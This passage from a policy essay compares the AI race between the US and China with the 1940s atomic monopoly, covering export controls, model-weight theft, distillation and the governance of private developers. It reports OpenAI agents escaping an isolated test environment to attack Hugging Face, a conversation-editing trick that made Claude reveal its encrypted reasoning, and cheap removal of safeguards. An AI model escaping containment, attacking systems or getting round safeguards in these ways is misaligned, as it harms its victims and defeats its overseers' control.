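Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, lags behind it in both the quantity and the quality of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese memory, that share could stay around 1% through 2028. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States this year. Both estimates come from American organisations, and the Institute for Progress favours strict controls, but Huawei has admitted that it can't meet demand.

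The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for its newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Chinese chipmakers often buy memory on the grey market for several times the normal price. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. At the September price, they would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion.

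Huawei has also moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, calls the schedule change more interesting than a chip launch. But a chip that arrives early in small numbers doesn't help much, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training their models. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this partly to the software for Chinese chips, which has more bugs and poorer documentation.

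### Why a leaky embargo can still work

Groves assumed that an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Uranium doesn't wear out on any timescale that matters to a weapons programme, so a country has to collect its 100 tons only once. The Trust could therefore slow the Soviet Union down only until Soviet mines had produced that much.

Chips lose their value much faster, because everyone else keeps buying better ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If this growth is steady, the total stock also doubles every nine months, and half of the world's AI computing power is less than nine months old. A country that starts with a share *s* of the stock and gets nothing more would have, after *t* months,

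share = s × 2^(−t/9)

China's share would fall from 10% to about 6% after 6.5 months, 4% after a year and 2.5% after 18 months. In practice China makes, smuggles and rents chips, so its share would fall more slowly. But a chip embargo can let in a lot of chips and still widen the gap, as long as the rival's stock grows more slowly than the leader's, whereas a uranium embargo that let in 100 tons would have failed.

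By the same formula, even a perfect embargo would take 9 months to halve China's share, which is longer than the present lead. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer still. The ban on ASML's best machines began in 2019 and is a large part of the reason Huawei makes so few good chips in 2026. If a government restricts these machines only after it sees a dangerous system, the controls will take effect too late.

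Shares may also be the wrong measure. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that China only has to concentrate enough chips in one company to match the largest American training runs. Its example is xAI's Memphis cluster of about 100,000 chips, which would be less than 4% of China's 2.7 million H100-equivalents. On this view, chips are like uranium in that a rival needs only a threshold amount, which China can reach.

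But the threshold keeps rising. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI studied has 7% of the computing power of xAI's newer data centre, Colossus 2, which is the largest in the world. CSIS itself expects that if current trends continue, training one frontier model in 2030 will take millions of chips. China can probably concentrate enough chips for now, but would find this harder each year.

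| | Uranium, 1945–1949 | AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | 97% of current output, but only 35% of low-grade reserves | One maker of the best lithography machines, three main makers of advanced memory |
| Substitutes | Ore in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, at high cost | Huawei's chips, weaker and scarce until about 2030 |
| How long the input stays useful | Indefinitely | A few years, as newer chips dwarf the old stock |
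| Detectability at borders | Low, since much of the ore never crossed a border the Americans could watch | Mixed: customs records expose some smuggling, while renting moves only data |
| Commercial cost to the seller | Small, since uranium had little other use | A Chinese market of about $50 billion, though other buyers take the chips for now |

### The case for controls, and the case against

Supporters of the controls argue that they work where governments enforce them. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that, based on computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones. That is twice their actual lag, and distillation accounts for much of the difference. If the estimate is right, the chip controls are already slowing Chinese developers a lot, and the lag would be longer if American companies made their models harder to copy. The estimate is uncertain because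 it depends on an assumption about how much computing power matters compared with talent and ideas.

Opponents say that an embargo gives the rival's industry a protected market. Before the controls, Chinese companies had good reason to buy from Nvidia. Now they need Chinese chips. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and a smaller company, Cambricon, are set to dominate the country's AI server market. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The Trust had a similar effect in the 1940s, when the uranium shortage led Soviet geologists to search for ore, and they found enough to end it.

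The H200 provides a rough test of the argument that export controls drove China to make its own chips. If they did, relaxing them should have brought Chinese customers back, but few orders came after the United States relaxed them in December 2025. Beijing seems to want its own chip industry whatever Washington sells it. Opponents of the controls can reply that Beijing wants one because it learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on American supplies, and that one offer couldn't undo three years of denial. Both explanations may be true, but either way selling H200s now wouldn't do much to slow Huawei down.

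Epoch AI expects China's shortage of memory to ease by 2030, when Huawei's weaker chips become the Chinese industry's main limit. Export controls would then have given the leader several years, but also a stronger competitor afterwards. That is worthwhile if the leader uses those years to set up a security regime, but not if it uses them only to stay ahead.

Controls might also make a regime harder to negotiate. Stalin knew from his spies that the Americans had been secretly buying up the world's uranium, so he had good reason to suspect the motive behind the early survey of Soviet resources that Baruch proposed. The United States announced the November 2026 rule four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the two still agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is only weak evidence that controls don't hinder negotiations, because the agreement doesn't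 limit either country's AI.

Third countries may resent the controls more than China does. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not the target of the November rule, but Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to all four. A security regime would need these countries because they host data centres that inspectors would want to see. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. These records could later help inspectors count chips.

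The leader could also bargain with access to chips, offering to restore it in exchange for inspections or limits on dangerous systems. The offer would be worth more to Moonshot, which expects its development cycle to double, than the H200 has been to Beijing. But China would have to believe that the supply would last after it accepted the terms. Washington approved the H200 in December 2025 and restricted rented chips eleven months later, so Chinese officials have little reason to plan around an American promise.

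## Keeping the technology from being copied

Export controls make it harder for a rival to build the technology on its own, but they help much less if the rival can copy what the leader has already built. The Soviet Union copied much of the design of the American atomic bomb, and an AI model is far easier to copy than a bomb.

### What the spies passed on

Soviet agents were collecting atomic secrets before the United States had a serious bomb project. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists estimated what a bomb would need and cost. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Moscow had this summary about as early as American scientists had the report, because the head of the American programme had filed away his copy without showing it to them.

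In March 1943 the Soviets learned that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would make plutonium, which also works in a bomb. The information probably came from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme. Fuchs later moved to Los Alamos, and in October 1945 he passed on a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, the type that destroyed Nagasaki. The physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, also at Los Alamos, supplied parts of the design too. One Soviet estimate put all the stolen material at 10,000 typed pages.

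Few of the spies wanted money. The Soviet Union was an American ally during the war, and its recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than payment. The United States was openly sending the Soviets industrial information and even agreed to send them a kilogram of uranium, though American officials made sure the metal was impure.

Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building the bomb. Richard Rhodes says two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945. If so, the American monopoly would have lasted 61 to 73 months without the spies instead of 49, which means the spying shortened it by a fifth to a third. Nobody can check these estimates, but they give a rough standard for judging how much copying matters in AI.

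### Groves and the blueprints

In his 1948 magazine article dismissing Soviet industry, General Groves also wrote that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a bomb even if the United States had sent it "complete blueprints of the Manhattan Project" on the day Japan surrendered. He said the blueprints for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge alone would weigh more than 230 tons.

Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this view to American industrialists whom Groves consulted in 1945:

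- An official of DuPont, which had built the Hanford plutonium plant, said that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things".
- DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, estimated at least four or five years for a plant like Hanford, assuming the Soviets had the basic plans.
- The president of Westinghouse thought that an electromagnetic plant for separating uranium would take at least three years, with help from captured German technicians.
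- A vice president of Union Carbide gave at least ten years for a gas diffusion plant, another way of separating uranium, without American knowledge.

Houghton thinks Groves went wrong by assuming that the Soviets would do everything the American way. But Carpenter, one of the industrialists, had given Groves a good estimate. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the most important plant was one like Hanford, and Soviet spies had supplied the plans. The Soviets took four years, as Carpenter had suggested they might. Groves's estimate of ten years matches the one for the slowest kind of plant.

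Still, he was right that a design is not a bomb. Even with 10,000 pages of secrets, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium. Stealing an AI company's research secrets is similar, since the thief still needs chips to train a model. Stealing the model weights is more like stealing the plutonium, because the training has already happened.

### Stealing a model

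Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how small such a theft could be. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. A one-gigabit line carries a billion bits a second, so copying the file takes

22.4 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 22,400 seconds, or about 6.2 hours

The real file is smaller because Moonshot stores most parameters in half a byte. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists it at 1.56 terabytes, which would take three and a half hours to copy. Moonshot lets anyone download K3, so nobody needs to steal it. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and don't usually publish the size of those models, but the files are probably not vastly bigger.

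A company can make its weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At 10 megabits a second, copying the 2.8 terabytes of weights would take 26 days, which gives security staff more time to notice the theft.

A thief also needs chips to run the model. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the non-profit Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips in its setup for K3, while the minimum for a popular program for running models is eight chips of a recent Nvidia type. Mozilla describes K3 as open but says most people who have it can't run it. The need for chips would stop many criminals but not a government. China probably has enough chips to run thousands of copies, though serving a stolen model to a whole country would be harder.

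The advantage from stealing an AI model is also temporary. Suppose a rival is 6.5 months behind, steals the leader's best model and does nothing except run it. After 6.5 months, the rival's own models are as good as the stolen one, so the theft no longer helps, and the leader has a much stronger model. Stolen atomic secrets stayed useful for longer, because a bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949.

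But a rival could also use the stolen model to do AI research or to train its own models, which could permanently shorten its lag. A model that can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid also stays dangerous, however old it is, until someone fixes those flaws.

### How well companies guard their weights

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

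| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A rival state would probably make stealing a frontier model a top priority if the model could change the balance of power. To protect its lead from such a state, the leader would need security level 5, the highest level in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought reaching this level would take years of work and help from governments.

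Companies reveal little about how well they protect their models. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections called ASL-3, designed to stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated states, which is roughly RAND's third security level. A later Anthropic risk report still lists ASL-2 and ASL-3 as the company's protection levels and covers the security of model weights in a separate appendix. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, since a company that published its weaknesses would be helping thieves.

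AI may also make attackers stronger. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no state behind them, and a gang with good AI might soon match the state hackers whom RAND placed at level 4. By contrast, people who worked at Los Alamos leaked its secrets despite the guards and fences.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation lets a rival get much of a model's ability without stealing the model. The rival trains its own model on the stronger model's answers, in addition to the internet text that language models usually learn from first.

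Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why copying is attractive. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The share was a twentieth in early 2024. A rival that trains on the resulting model's answers can skip much of this costly trial and error. In one study, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

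Distillation is also a normal technique that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS 2026). The American complaint is about adversarial distillation, in which a company extracts the abilities of a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic has made most of the specific accusations. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how Chinese companies buy access from resellers. One reseller, it says, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. In September Anthropic accused five Chinese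 companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

In July the Chinese government called the accusations baseless and described American threats of sanctions as "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). By September it was promising "countermeasures" if Washington used the accusations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies also deny that distillation explains their progress.

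Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has consistently supported export controls, so its evidence deserves some caution. The best support for its account comes from Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance. He told his AI staff in July to stop distilling other companies' models, which suggests that some of them had been doing it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of Zhang describing distillation as merely replicating what Claude can already do.

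American companies copy too. The South China Morning Post claims that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own models.

### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

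Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. Anthropic sends this reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, and the customer's software sends the blocks back with each new message so that Claude can continue from them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic's servers now reject a request if the earlier conversation has changed. On the newest models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, so distillers can't reuse their saved blocks on a new account after a ban.

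Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation, which makes failed attempts expensive. These measures together may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI now hides its models' full reasoning too, and says its testers' success rate in recovering it fell from 54% to under 1%.

These figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Distillers can buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. A model's actions also remain visible when its reasoning is hidden. When Claude writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can see which files it edits and which tests it runs,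 and a rival can train a model on that. Chinese companies seem to have copied coding ability the most, and both automated AI research and cyberattacks depend on it.

It is also unclear how much a complete block on distillation would achieve. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. If this is right, Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the starting data, which would be slower and more expensive but feasible. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the right data can help a company catch up much faster, but calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed".

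### Published methods and people who move

Rivals can also learn how a model works without using it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip among researchers, researchers changing employers, and outsiders rebuilding a system from public information as ways this happens. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although its makers had published only limited information.

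Fuchs broke the law when he told the Soviets about the bomb, but an AI researcher can legally take a job in another country and bring years of experience. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the leading AI researchers worldwide earned their first degrees at Chinese universities, and a growing share of these graduates now take jobs in China. In testimony to a congressional committee on China, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese companies have published innovations American researchers recognise as genuine.

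Ord thinks that even a company as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to a determined spy service within about two months to two years. If a company led its rival by 6.5 months, a leak after two months would be serious, but one after two years would hardly matter because the rival would probably have had the idea already. Ord concludes that developers can't leave safety research until just before a powerful system is ready, since their rivals will be close behind.

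### What following the leader is worth

The most careful public estimate of how much Chinese AI owes to American AI is ChinaTalk's, from December 2026, that China's lag of six to seven months would be 13 to 14 if it could not follow in America's tracks. It rests mainly on work by IFP, which reasoned in two steps:

1. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, the 16-to-one American advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
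2. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments.

The remainder is encouragingly close to the seven months that Epoch AI measures on average, but the first step is sensitive to the ratio of computing power. If every doubling is worth the same number of months, a ratio of 16 means four doublings at 3.25 months each. Epoch AI's count of chips by country gives a ratio of about seven, or 2.8 doublings, and a lead of only nine months. Following would then be worth two and a half months instead of six and a half. The ratio of 16 is probably better here because it compares companies and includes rented chips, but the difference between the two results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

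If Chinese companies use their chips better, some of the 6.5 months comes from skill rather than copying. The ChinaTalk article is doubtful, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find improvements faster. It suggests that following is worth more than 6.5 months, since Chinese companies can also wait and buy specialised training data for a fraction of what American companies paid. It would also add two months to the American lead for models that companies hold back before release. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research group in Washington, similarly concludes that the gap could almost double without distillation, though he starts from a gap of three to six months.

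If these estimates are right, following the leader shortens the AI lead by about half, while spying cut the atomic monopoly by at most a third. Following also happens continuously, so a leader that reveals less keeps more of its lead. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months to test it. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the balance might hardly change.

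The October defences will test the estimate that distillation is worth six months. If they hold and the estimate is right, the Chinese lag should grow well beyond seven months in 2027. In late November Ahmed reported that Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for Moonshot's, the best Chinese one. But the index's methods had recently changed. American limits on rented chips also took effect the same month, so a longer lag wouldn't show whether the limits or the defences had caused it.

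### Secrecy or openness

Guarding American model weights can keep an ability from the rest of the world only until a Chinese company matches it and publishes its own weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded those weights, no one can take them back. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its K3 model on 27 July 2026, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses for training (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The technology analyst Alvin Graylin told DW that open release lets Chinese companies enlist programmers around the world to test and improve their models.

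Releasing a model's weights is dangerous mainly because people can then remove its safeguards. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites British government researchers who found that this takes only a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. But he argues that restricting access may undermine safety. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model almost as easily, for under $0.20, through the service that let customers adapt it. Most countries also lack the chips to train their own frontier models, so open weights are their main way to get an AI they control. If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unauthorised tools and providers that Western regulators can't see.

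His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions make the world less safe overall. The comparison with the closed model also overlooks that OpenAI can watch who adapts its models and cut them off, while nobody can watch a file on a private computer. Yet he is right that demand moves elsewhere. In August, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hundreds of models, were Chinese with open weights. A leader that wants other countries to join a security regime can't simply refuse them the technology.

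Broad restrictions could also hurt the leader's own industry. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warns that general laws against distillation would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, because nearly everyone uses the technique. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to measure how much distillation contributes to the threat before adding restrictions.

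In the 1940s, secrecy hid the bomb from the American public and most of Congress better than from Stalin. When Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about it in 1944, Churchill refused to make any concession to them. Ord thinks there was little to lose by telling them, since Soviet spies already had much of the information, but he is unsure whether Bohr's plan would have prevented the Cold War.

Some people even think a leader should prefer a rival that copies. AI Under Heaven compares Chinese AI companies to Soviet chipmakers, who never caught up because officials ordered them to copy American chips exactly. A rival that depends on American models would have to slow down if the Americans did, which would make an agreement on pace easier to reach. On this view, cutting off Chinese companies' access to Claude may push them to develop their own methods.

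The comparison with Soviet chips may mislead, because copying the American bomb didn't leave Soviet physicists dependent on copying. The United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a partly fusion-powered weapon the next year and a true fusion bomb in 1955. The copied bomb gave the Soviets a working weapon and time to design the next one themselves. ByteDance is now trying to do the same in AI. Zhang has admitted that his company is falling behind as a result, but it has other income and can afford to wait.

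## Bringing private developers under the regime

Companies make most of the important decisions in AI because they build, own and sell the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, designed their own defences against distillation, and ByteDance's founder told his staff to stop copying. A government that wants to bargain with a rival over AI therefore has to offer limits on models it doesn't own, a problem the United States did not have with nuclear weapons in 1946.

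### What the government owned in 1946

Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide worked on the Manhattan Project as contractors, but the government paid for the plants and owned them. Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, President Truman signed Senator McMahon's bill into law. The result, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, moved the army's project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members and made the government's monopoly permanent:

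- **Plants.** The Commission became the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". Private laboratories could keep smaller facilities for research.
- **Material.** All the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country belonged to the Commission, including any that someone might produce later. Private holders received compensation, and the Commission could let them keep the material but not own it.
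- **Weapons.** The Commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He also decided how much bomb material it would produce each year.
- **Information.** "Restricted data" covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using it for power. Passing such data on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Act also revoked patents that were useful only for bombs or bomb material.

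With these powers, a president could make Moscow an offer and carry it out. He could stop bomb production by withholding his yearly consent, and the Commission could open its own plants to foreign inspectors. The Act also provided that a treaty approved by the Senate, or another international agreement approved by Congress, would override any conflicting part of it.

Government ownership made an American promise possible, but the president still needed Congress. The Act also made one kind of concession harder. It barred any exchange of information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress had declared that effective international safeguards existed. This put into law the American position that control had to come before sharing, which the Soviet Union was rejecting in New York.

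### What Washington can promise about AI

Investors finance AI companies because they expect their worldwide sales to grow, so a company whose frontier model is limited loses customers at once and may lose funding later. Zaidi and Dafoe expected the private sector to keep advancing AI science whatever governments did.

A rival that negotiated with Washington would want to know which promises it could keep:

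| What a rival might ask for | United States after the 1946 Act | United States in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop making the dangerous systems | The president withholds his yearly consent | No AI law gives the government this power, though several bills would |
| Let inspectors in | The government owns the plants | The companies have to agree |
| Keep new producers out | Private ownership of bomb-scale plants is a crime | Anyone with enough chips may train a model |
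| Hand facilities to an international body | Possible if Congress approves | The government would first have to acquire them |
| Stop the technology spreading abroad | Export ban and secrecy law | Export controls, which the government used on two models in June 2026 |

The last row is the exception, and the June order shows how far the power goes. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's use for cyber security tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed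 written support for the government's position.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June after an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

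The order showed that Washington can make a company withdraw a model almost overnight. But it restricted only who could use the models. American citizens were still allowed to use them, and the order did not require Anthropic to stop developing stronger ones. A Chinese official would learn that Washington can keep American AI from China, which China already knew, but not whether it can restrain American AI development. Foreign customers learned that they could suddenly lose a service because of a dispute they had no part in, which hurts a leader that hopes to attract other states with its AI.

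In EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself asks for a different kind of power, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Voluntary pledges

Voluntary promises are the weakest way to bring companies into a regime. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, had included one of the strongest such promises, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

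There is a reasonable case for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. Hatz describes a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. But that danger also makes the new policy of little use to a foreign government, because the promise now lapses when competitors are close, which is when outsiders would most want it to hold.

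Six companies made a joint promise on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and commits each company to four layers of oversight:

1. technical controls that monitor models in training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to get into other systems;
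2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it was described as "morally binding" and that its commitments may later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor.

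Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same day. If the companies keep to this schedule, the minimum standards will be in place four months after the signing, a delay equal to nearly two-thirds of a 6.5-month lead. That is still faster than Congress, which has been considering a frontier AI bill since July without passing one.

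For a rival state, the Accord's main defect is that it has no penalty for companies that break their promise to the president. It gives him no legal means to make them comply, so Chinese negotiators would be relying on a promise that even the American government couldn't enforce.

### Whether a company can vouch for its own systems

Any pledge also assumes that the company knows what its systems are doing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing their cyber skills in a supposedly isolated environment. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company did not find until four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

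If OpenAI had promised in early July that its agents were not attacking anyone, it would have been sincere but wrong, and the American government could have passed that promise on to Beijing in good faith.

The incident is somewhat encouraging. OpenAI traced the attack to itself, published its findings and let outside researchers, including METR, investigate. A company that wanted to hide its failures would not have done this. Still, OpenAI might have said much less if the victim had not already gone public.

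The 1946 planners worried that a government might secretly divert plutonium, which was an easier problem because plutonium doesn't leave a plant unless somebody takes it. One difference Zaidi and Dafoe list is that accidents with nuclear weapons are probably easier to manage than accidents with AI, because bombs and power plants are not complex adaptive systems. An AI regime has to cover what the systems do as well as what their owners intend, and an owner may be the wrong source for how its system behaves.

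### Audits

Outside auditors could catch some of what a company misses. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most developed American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack. The government would license independent verification organisations, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. These auditors could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An auditor that judged a model an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

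Government licensing of auditors would improve on the Accord because an auditor could lose its licence for being lenient. But the company would still pay the auditor, as public companies pay their accountants. Auditors would also need people who understand frontier models well, and most of those people work for the AI companies.

Illinois and California have their own audit laws, and the fight over such state laws has shaped the federal bill. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws survive. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal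 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objecting to an earlier proposal to freeze state rules for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Fiefia's own bill would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An administration that fights a state's reporting rule would have trouble persuading Beijing that it will impose much heavier duties on developers under a treaty.

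### Licences and emergency orders

Audits show a government what a company is doing, but to keep a promise to a rival, the government must also be able to make the company stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release. That matters because the most capable systems may never go on sale, as most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected.

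Other bills go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

A licensing system would reverse the usual order by requiring a company to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. The 1946 Act offers a model, since anyone who wanted to use atomic energy commercially needed a licence, which the Commission could revoke. Licence holders had to meet safety standards and share technical data. The Act also told the Commission to refuse or restrict any licence that might help to create a monopoly, which answers the current objection that AI licences protect big companies from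 competition.

The Commission could not issue the first licence for any new use until Congress had received a report and then been in session for 90 days. Ninety days is almost half the estimated lead in AI. An AI licensing office would have to work far faster than the Commission did, or much of the lead would pass while developers waited for licences.

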